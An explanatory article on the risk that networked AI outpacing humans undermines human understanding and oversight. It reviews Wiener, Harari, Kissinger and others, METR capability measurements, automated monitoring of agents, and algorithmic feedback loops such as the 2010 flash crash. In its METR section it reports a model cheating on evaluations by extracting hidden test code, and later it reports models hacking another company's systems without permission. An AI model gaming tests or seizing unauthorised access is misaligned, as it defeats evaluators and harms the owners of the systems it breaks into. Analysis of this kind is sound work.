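# Being governed by algorithms people cannot understand: the risk from networked AI that outperforms humans

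## The worry and where it comes from

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. Algorithms sort search results, set prices, and help decide whether a person gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence. Since at least the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and historians have worried that connected algorithms act faster and to greater effect than people can follow, so that people first stop understanding and then lose control of the systems that decide for them.

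In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that people everywhere might come to live inside "a web of unfathomable algorithms that manage our lives", unable to understand the forces that control them, let alone stop them. He was worried about computers making a growing number of decisions like those about mortgages, jobs and prison sentences. He considered robots shooting people in the streets an unlikely scenario and a distraction.

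### The argument in steps

Different writers stress different parts of the worry, and few set out all of it. Put in order, the parts form a six-step argument.

1. Algorithms outperform unaided people at more and more tasks.
2. The algorithms act on one another, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next and the result depends on the whole network.
3. People cannot follow how the systems reach their results, or cannot follow in time.
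4. Oversight therefore fails, because the people who should check the systems cannot judge what they are checking.
5. Competition favours handing decisions over anyway: the firm or army that waits for human judgement loses to the one that does not.
6. In the end the systems rule people, unless people merge with them, that is, join human and machine cognition.

The claims about performance and interaction are factual. Anyone can test them, task by task and market by market, though the word "unaided" in step 1 deserves attention, since people at work mostly have tools, and a doctor with a diagnostic program is a different competitor from a doctor without one. The claims about opacity and oversight are half fact and half forecast. Researchers can measure how well people understand today's systems and how often they catch the errors. Whether understanding will catch up with systems far more capable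 than these, or fall further behind, is a prediction. Step 5 is a forecast too, and it rests on an assumption about incentives: that handing over pays, and that no law or custom gets in the way. (Some researchers call the slow version of this process gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over economy, culture and state.)

Step 6 mixes a forecast with value judgements. A driver who lets a navigation program choose the route is not ruled by it in any sense that most people would mind. Calling an arrangement "rule", and calling it bad even where the systems decide well, depends on a view about what people are owed. "Must merge" is a recommendation that follows only if there is no other way out.

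The steps also depend on one another less evenly than the numbering suggests. Competition can push people to hand decisions to software that its makers fully understand, and people have long relied on things they could not explain, such as some medicines. So a weak step in the middle would not show whether the worry is justified.

### Algorithms, networks and loops

People write some algorithms line by line. Others come out of a process of learning from data. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained the difference with programs that played checkers. In the simplest kind, the programmer picks some factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and gives each a numerical weight. The program scores every legal move, for instance as a weighted sum

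$V = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$

where each $f$ is a factor and each $w$ its weight, and plays the move with the highest score. An opponent soon notices that it plays rigidly. A learning program uses the same factors but stops from time to time to go through the record of past games, looking for the weights that would best have matched the games it won as against those it lost or drew. Then it plays on with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working.

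People still chose the factors in Wiener's learning program, but they mostly don't in neural networks, which most current AI uses. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Large networks have billions of weights, and an engineer can print out every one of them and still not know why the network turned down a particular applicant.

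That is one source of opacity, which means that a system's workings or reasons are not accessible to the people concerned. Another is secrecy. Even a ten-line formula is opaque to a loan applicant if the bank does not disclose it.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and other software. While a chatbot might describe flights, an agent can search for them, compare them, book one and pay for it. This matters to the worry because an agent's actions reach other programs with no person in between.

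Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. She is in the loop if she must approve each decision, on the loop if the system acts by itself but she can step in, and out of the loop if she has no part in the decisions. A loan officer who signs every refusal is in the loop, while one who watches refusals on a screen and can halt them is on it. Someone with a stop button is out of the loop in practice if the machine finishes before she can react.

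### Wiener: criticism that comes too late

Wiener made this last point in a lecture in December 1959, which the journal *Science* published the following May. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the lecture, he argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that the machine must therefore always remain subject to them. His counterexample was checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, could beat the person who had programmed them.

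Wiener accepted that people could perhaps understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he warned that this might happen long after the machine had finished its work. Human criticism would then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant", like the reaction of a driver who realises what is happening only once the car has hit the wall. The machine only has to be faster than its operator for this to happen, not more intelligent.

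Wiener also argued that, because control works by feedback, an off-switch is useless unless the operator has the information to know when to use it, a point later discussions often pass over. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

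Wiener thought that improving machines brought nearer the catastrophe predicted by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines take control of mankind. His evidence, which came from a board game, was thin for such a large claim, and he himself expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. But his argument about time scales does not depend on this prediction. It also suggests a remedy, since slowing the machine or finding a quicker way to understand it would close the gap.

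### Aneesh: rule by code

The sociologist A. Aneesh studied how Indian software companies provided services to American corporations. In 1999 and 2000 he held about fifty formal interviews, and as many informal ones, with programmers and executives at some twenty firms in the United States and India. He concluded that software increasingly did what layers of managers had done, and he named this form of governance algocracy, the rule of the algorithm. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, traces the term to 2002.

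P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* reprints passages in which Aneesh compared algocracy with two older kinds of governance, bureaucracy and surveillance. Bureaucracy rules through offices, and people obey because they accept impersonal regulations. Surveillance rules through observation, as in Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Algocracy rules through code that shapes the environment so that workers can only do the work as prescribed. In Aneesh's example, a bank teller filling in a form on a screen cannot put the address where the phone number goes, so nobody needs to order her to do it right or punish her for doing it wrong. Aneesh argued that this kind of authority does not need the legitimacy that Max Weber thought every lasting authority required, because the teller has no other way of working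 to compare it with.

The form in this example does not outperform the teller or learn anything, and its designer could explain it in a minute. If Aneesh was right, people can be ruled by algorithms even if steps 1 and 3 never come true, so the worry is broader than one about intelligence. It is also less strange. Somebody designed the form and could redesign it, so any complaint the teller has is really against the bank. The philosopher John Danaher later extended the word from the workplace to governance by data-mining and prediction, and asked whether such governance can be legitimate.

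### Hillis and Kissinger: the end of explanation

In his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, the computer designer Danny Hillis argued that the Enlightenment taught people to predict and control nature by taking it apart, and that the computer was the highest expression of this approach. But people then used computers to build systems whose behaviour they could not fully understand. They had already built corporations and governments that were more powerful than any individual and had, in many senses, goals of their own. Hillis thought people now bargain with such creations and coax them in roughly the right direction instead of mastering them.

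The essay's most concrete evidence concerns programs that nobody wrote. Engineers can breed designs by simulated evolution, varying them at random and keeping the ones that work. The resulting program may be as hard to read as a circuit in the brain, and Hillis doubted that it even makes sense to ask what a given line of it is for. Some simulated walking machines that evolved on a supercomputer called the Connection Machine exploited an obscure rounding error in its arithmetic unit that the programmers had not known about. A learned solution can therefore depend on something its makers don't know. The case also fits Wiener's "sooner or later", since somebody must have worked out afterwards what the walkers were doing for Hillis to be able to describe it.

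Hillis used the term "the Entanglement" for the condition in which people and their technology, from contact lenses to search engines, are no longer separate. He said people should both fear and embrace it.

Two years later Henry Kissinger, in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), told a similar story with far more alarm. After hearing a talk about a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, the former US secretary of state wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He feared, among other things, that AI would reach the goals people set for it but be unable to explain how. He asked what would become of human consciousness if societies were "no longer able to interpret the world they inhabit" in terms that meant something to them. The philosopher Yuk Hui, in *What Begins After the End of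 the Enlightenment?* (2019), read the article as apparently suggesting that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was superseding the philosophy behind it, which is close to Hillis's thesis.

Kissinger's version of step 3 is much stronger than Wiener's, because slowing a machine down does not help if its decisions exceed what human language and reason can explain. But Kissinger posed this possibility as a question, offered no evidence that it is true, and acknowledged that he lacked technical competence. His main example also seems to conflict with one of his premises. He wrote that AI, unlike earlier automation, establishes its own objectives, but the program in his example had a single purpose, winning at Go, which people had given it.

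### Harari: new members of the network

Harari added a theory of what kind of thing a computer is. He argued that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating through an information network. Until recently, only the human members of such a network could make decisions or have ideas. Documents and printing presses only carried what people put into them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, Harari pointed out that AI can write a new commentary on the Bible, whereas Gutenberg's press could only copy the text. In the prologue to *Nexus*, which has a chapter called "The New Members", he writes, "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent." Once computers are members, information can pass from one to another along a chain with no people in it, which is how step 2 enters the modern form of the worry.

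Harari used "agent" more loosely than engineers do. He counted a program that scores mortgage applications as an agent because it produces a decision, whereas a knife or a bomb never decides whom to kill. A sceptic can answer that the score determines the outcome only because the bank has a policy of following it, which the bank could drop tomorrow. Step 5 is about whether the bank really could drop it while its competitors kept theirs.

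### What experts told Pew and Elon University

Three reports from a long series of expert canvassings give some idea of how widely people in the field share the worry. The Pew Research Center and Elon University produced the first two together, and Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center produced the third.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports the views of 979 technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists on whether, by 2030, AI would mostly enhance human capacities or lessen autonomy so much that most people would be no better off. Of the respondents, 63% were hopeful and 37% said that people would not be better off. Most respondents, hopeful or not, had concerns, and a prominent one was that people cede decisions to "black box" tools whose workings they never learn.

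Anderson and Rainie (2023), in *The Future of Human Agency*, asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers will build smart machines, bots and AI systems so that people can easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of these experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. One of the most common reasons respondents gave was that the companies and governments behind the systems have little incentive to give users control, so a "no" is not necessarily a prediction that machines will rule.

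*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a 2026 canvassing of 386 respondents, 82% of whom expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years or less. 56% thought that once AI is significantly more advanced, it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% said nearly half. The wording covers everything from influencing a decision, as a weather forecast does, to controlling it, as a locked door does.

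None of the three samples is random, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. For the 2026 report, the organisers invited more than 4,000 experts, and fewer than one in ten took part. The three questions also differ too much to show a trend, and it is a coincidence that 56% appears in both 2023 and 2026.

### Subordination, merging, or neither

People have drawn three conclusions from much the same premises. Harari feared subordination, in which nonhuman intelligence ends up running human affairs. He presented this as a danger rather than a certainty, as Wiener had done with Butler's prophecy.

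Those who favour merging accept most of the argument but conclude that if people cannot keep up with the machines, they should join them. Hillis thought that people had largely done so already, through search engines and institutions. Others favour a more physical merger. Bryan Johnson, who has a commercial interest in the idea because his company Kernel develops devices that connect brains to computers, told Anderson and colleagues that the outcome depends on whether economies put "radical human improvement" first, since people would otherwise become irrelevant. Many of the 2026 respondents hoped for a symbiosis in which people and AI would produce far more together than they could separately.

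Others deny, for different reasons, that these are the only two outcomes. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, said in the 2023 canvassing that society will be asking "which humans are in control", whether those humans understand what their systems do, and whether anyone will hold them to account. The researcher danah boyd said in 2018 that AI is a tool people will use for many purposes, including the pursuit of power, which contradicts Harari's slogan. The computational social scientist Jeremy Foote doubted that people would give up their agency. He expected them to exercise it in new places, above all in designing the systems, even where those systems work in ways their designers can't understand.

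Social scientists add that impersonal systems governed people long before computers did. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, described machine learning as both a system of classification, like a bureaucracy, and a self-adjusting means of allocation, like a market. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* predicts much messier and more varied futures than visions of an all-powerful AI suggest.

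These critics do not have to reject the whole argument. Matias could accept the first five steps and still say that the sixth is wrong about who rules. He and Harari disagree about whether the people who own and design the systems can still control them. If they can, the problem is the old one of some people having power over others, and courts, regulators and elections are at least the right kind of remedy. But if the owners cannot understand their own systems either, holding them to account would not give anyone back control.

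## Where algorithms exceed unaided people

Algorithms can outperform people in speed, ability (the range of tasks they can do) or effect (how much they change in the world). A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any accountant but cannot run a company. People who argue that humans are losing control often infer ability from speed, and effect from ability, as if the three were one quantity. The evidence that algorithms exceed people is overwhelming for speed, strong but patchy for ability and, so far, much weaker for effect.

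### Writing faster than anyone can read

A person who presses a button as soon as a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second, time enough for a high-speed trading program to place and cancel many orders. Most of what current AI produces is text or code, however, and to follow that people have to read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. They get through fiction slightly faster, at 260, because the words are shorter. (By one estimate, human thought itself runs at only about 10 bits a second.)

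Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word, so reading 238 words a minute comes to about 5 tokens a second. Writing speed depends on the model, the hardware and the price. Anthropic charges double for a mode of its Claude Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, one model writes roughly as much as ten people can read in the same time.

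In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If each of them writes 50 tokens a second without a pause, then

$30{,}000 \times 50 = 1{,}500{,}000$ tokens a second

$1{,}500{,}000 \div 5 = 300{,}000$ people reading at once

The number of agents is the only figure here that comes from Anthropic. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for other programs to finish, and if they wrote for a fifth of the time, 60,000 readers would be enough. But if readers worked eight-hour shifts, three times as many would be needed, and few people can check code as fast as they read a magazine. Under any plausible assumptions, reading what one company's agents write would take as many people as live in a sizeable town.

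Fewer people would be needed if they had to judge only what the agents do. Mint also reported that an automatic monitor analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, about 370 a second. If a person needed ten seconds for each, some 3,700 people would have to be at work at any moment, a number that a large company could hire. Anthropic instead uses programs to pick out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Managers of a firm with 30,000 employees also rely on samples, rules and other people's reports rather than reading every email. People are too slow to read everything the agents produce, but whether they can keep control by reading the right things is still an open question.

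### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how AI models' abilities grow comes from METR, a nonprofit. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to models. One of the harder tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing special code for graphics chips. It takes human programmers about eight hours.

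METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so the model completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5, from 2025.

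METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in early 2026, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as a finding that the model "could work for" that long, which is easy to misread as the model's own running time, though the model may finish much sooner. For success in 80% of attempts, its horizon is about four hours.

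The estimate includes "at least" because the curve can be located precisely only if the model fails some tasks. If a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, many values of $h$ fit the results about equally well, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. METR said that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

METR (2026) had a different difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. Successful cheating shows some ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure, so the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

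In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In the original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months.

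### Help for the machine

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard test, that compares models with people more directly. It consists of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. In September 2026, the Japanese outlet ASCII.jp reported in *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who had solved them, and on average it used 51.7% fewer actions than people did.

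But the 99.9% score was achieved with software that preserves the model's reasoning state between steps. On the standard software, which is the same for every model, the best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, also pointed out that the puzzles are closed environments and that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

The 37-point difference complicates any comparison with "unaided" people, because the model itself uses aids. People may also do better on the test with a notebook than when they have to keep everything in their heads. Whether AI has passed people at such puzzles therefore depends partly on which aids each side may use, although a score of 99.9% leaves people almost no room to do better, even with a notebook.

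### Where systems still fall short

Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction.

An AI system can produce work that no person could check by reading but that a simple program can check. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It ran to 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At five seconds a line, a person reading without sleep would need more than two and a half years for the long version and about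 four days for the short one. This account comes from a commentator rather than a mathematical journal.

Models do much worse on tasks where someone has to judge quality. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *GDPx*, the industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported that the best model scored 12% on a new benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, law and finance. This is weaker evidence, because the benchmark's designers wanted it to be hard for the best models, and a low score on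 such a test does not show that people would do better.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed, on their own, at tasks from the company's research. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

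In October, doubling the length of the task lowered success by only 11 percentage points. A curve this flat also means that agents fail at many short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raised their success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible instructions. For Google, he found about nine minutes. He concluded that projections from benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research by a factor of more than thirty.

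That factor compares real work with an extrapolation. Sixteen minutes is a fifteenth of the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview, an older model. Naam notes that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. This difference in yardsticks could explain much of this fifteenfold gap. Even if it does, the agents still fail at one in five quarter-hour jobs, and an employee with that failure rate would need a good deal of supervision.

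### From code written to software used

Even a reliable system may change little if later steps hold up its output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. The table shows the increase once developers had adopted every generation of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

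| Stage | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

At the very start of the chain, the number of lines of code rose to about 17 times its earlier level.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh human effort. For a single stage, with equal weights to keep it simple, output is

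$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \dfrac{1}{\sigma}$

where $X$ is the code that arrives, $H$ is the human effort at this stage and $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimated $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Now let $X$ rise to 2.8, the measured increase in commits, and leave $H$ alone. Output rises only to about 1.24, and with an unlimited supply of code it would never get past 1.26. The equal weights are purely illustrative, but the ceiling doesn't depend on them. As long as people have to review the code and $\sigma$ is below 1, more code alone cannot raise output beyond a fixed limit.

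The results for finished software are even less impressive. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data cannot show whether many of the additional apps were poor or people need time to find them. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have made more difference. Because developers chose when to adopt the tools, the study cannot rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment could, although it includes checks such as running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

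AI companies may be the exception. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate. Faster progress on well-specified tasks is also a gain in ability, which would affect the world only once people outside the company used the better models.

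### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the gap between AI's abilities and its effects part of a general view of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can be important. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that is on its way to becoming superintelligent and escaping human control.

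Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparing AI with unaided people is a mistake. People today can do far more than their ancestors could because they have better technology, not better brains. AI is part of that technology, so a model should be compared with a person, or better a team, using good software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that programs far outperform people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess in this way. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

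Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Power requires access to accounts, machinery and money as well as intelligence. People can decide what access a system gets, audit how it uses that access, and withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to become a growing part of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption is slow. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the development of products, such as a code editor that uses one, and from diffusion, in which people try the products and then adapt to them. Each stage has its own pace. For example, factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to rearrange their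 buildings and their workers' jobs to make full use of electricity. In a later piece, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that no threshold of capability triggers sudden effects.

The findings on software fit this view well, especially since programmers adopt new tools quickly and face few regulations. The failures at open-ended work fit it too, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that they did not surprise him. The claim about power looks less secure. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI found in 2026 that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had given them access to. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the episode calls for the controls they recommend, and they may be right. But a model that can break into systems can gain access that nobody gave it, so capability and power are not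 as separate as the argument requires.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the essay has stayed popular mainly because people wish it were true. Its author admits to sharing that wish. This may well explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

### When the person is the slowest part

A better objection is that tools stop helping once the person who uses them is the slowest part of the work. Take a job of ten hours, nine of which go on writing and one on checking and deciding. A tool that writes ten times as fast cuts the job to 1.9 hours. One that writes a hundred times as fast cuts it to about 1.1. In general, if a tool speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

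$\dfrac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$

which can never exceed $1/(1-p)$, or ten in this example. From then on, even a perfect tool saves almost nothing, and the only way to go much faster is to shorten the person's hour or leave it out.

The evidence for slow effects also suggests that firms have a reason to remove the human review that protects human control today. If releases rise by 30% while commits rise by 180% because people still have to review the code, a firm that skipped the review could release much more. The human share of the work is already shrinking at Anthropic, according to the company. Mint reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

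Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a person who slows the work down can still be useful. If the hour of checking catches mistakes that would make the product fail, a firm that skips it will lose to a firm that keeps it. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the person still adds to the result, which researchers can measure.

The most direct test would give the same real tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people with AI, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If people with AI stayed ahead of AI alone, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the fair comparison. If that lead disappeared, or people started to make the results worse, the tools would no longer benefit from having a human user. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a related method, in which participants were randomly assigned an older or a newer Claude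 model and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Better models apparently still make people faster, but this figure alone doesn't show how much of the work the people were doing.

The software data could also help. If releases and use start to catch up with the amount of code, it will matter how firms achieved this. If they used tools that made reviewers faster and more accurate, that would support the view of AI as a normal technology. If they stopped reviewing and their products were no worse, that would support the objection. If the products got worse, that would suggest human review had been worth the delay, but not that firms would accept the delay.

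## What happens when algorithms act on one another

A program that works well by itself may work badly among other programs. Tests usually hold a program's surroundings fixed, but in a market those surroundings include other programs that react to it. If each reaction provokes a bigger one, a small disturbance can grow into something that nobody designed. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on trading programs, bots and self-driving cars, states that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the people alone or the machines alone.

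### The book that cost $23.7 million

In 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that was out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91 plus shipping. Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he thought this was a joke until he checked the next day and saw that the prices of both new copies had risen.

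Eisen kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$

and after $n$ rounds a starting price $p_0$ had become

$p_n = p_0 \times 1.2684^{\,n}$

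A price starting at $100 takes about 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks, to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. Eisen's observations fit the formula. At the end of his second day of watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring that to $23.7 million.

Each seller's rule makes sense if the other's price stays fixed. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, in which case it would need a margin to buy the book from someone else first. The price rose because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1 per cent, the product would have been about 0.9993 and the price would have drifted slowly down.

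Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic, so opacity was not the cause. But each seller knew only its own rule, and neither had set a maximum price. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, presumably because a person had noticed. The episode was harmless because shoppers could ignore the listing, but in a stock market other programs may act on a strange price within milliseconds.

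### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, published the official inquiry as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010).

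At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The firm left the sale to a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

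Such a rule treats heavy trading as a sign that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold anything for long. The official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, compares this trading to passing a "hot potato". In 14 seconds, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, their trading alone required selling about 2,400 more contracts, roughly twelve times their net purchases.

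The fall also spread from futures to shares. Some traders profit from small price differences between the futures and the underlying shares. As the futures fell, these traders bought futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. According to the report's figures, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and by 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. By then, long-term sellers had sold some 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers had bought. The program's sales were larger than this gap, which helps explain why journalists blamed it in headlines. Chilton nevertheless concluded that there was "no one culprit", and the same program might have found enough buyers on a calm day.

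### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's circuit breaker stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. A halt interrupts the loop because no program can produce a new price for the others to react to. It also gives anyone who thinks the price is too low time to offer to buy. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

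After the crash, US regulators extended the idea to individual shares. Under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchanges calculate a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and accept no trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

A circuit breaker slows the machines down, which is one of the remedies Wiener's argument suggested. It doesn't require anyone to understand why the price is falling. But it needs a number that reliably shows something is wrong, and an exchange through which every trade has to pass. Amazon knew both prices of the fly book and could have imposed a limit, but AI agents working for different companies might have no such number in common and no single system through which all their actions pass.

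### Jumps too fast for people

A discussion paper published by the UK Government points out that the flash crash was still slow enough for a person to intervene, at least in principle, with a big enough "stop" button. Other price movements are too fast for that. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) studied 18,520 price jumps in US shares between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day across the market. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in one direction before moving the other way, and changed by more than 0.8% in total, in under a second and a half. One crash and one spike they give as examples each lasted 25 thousandths of a second.

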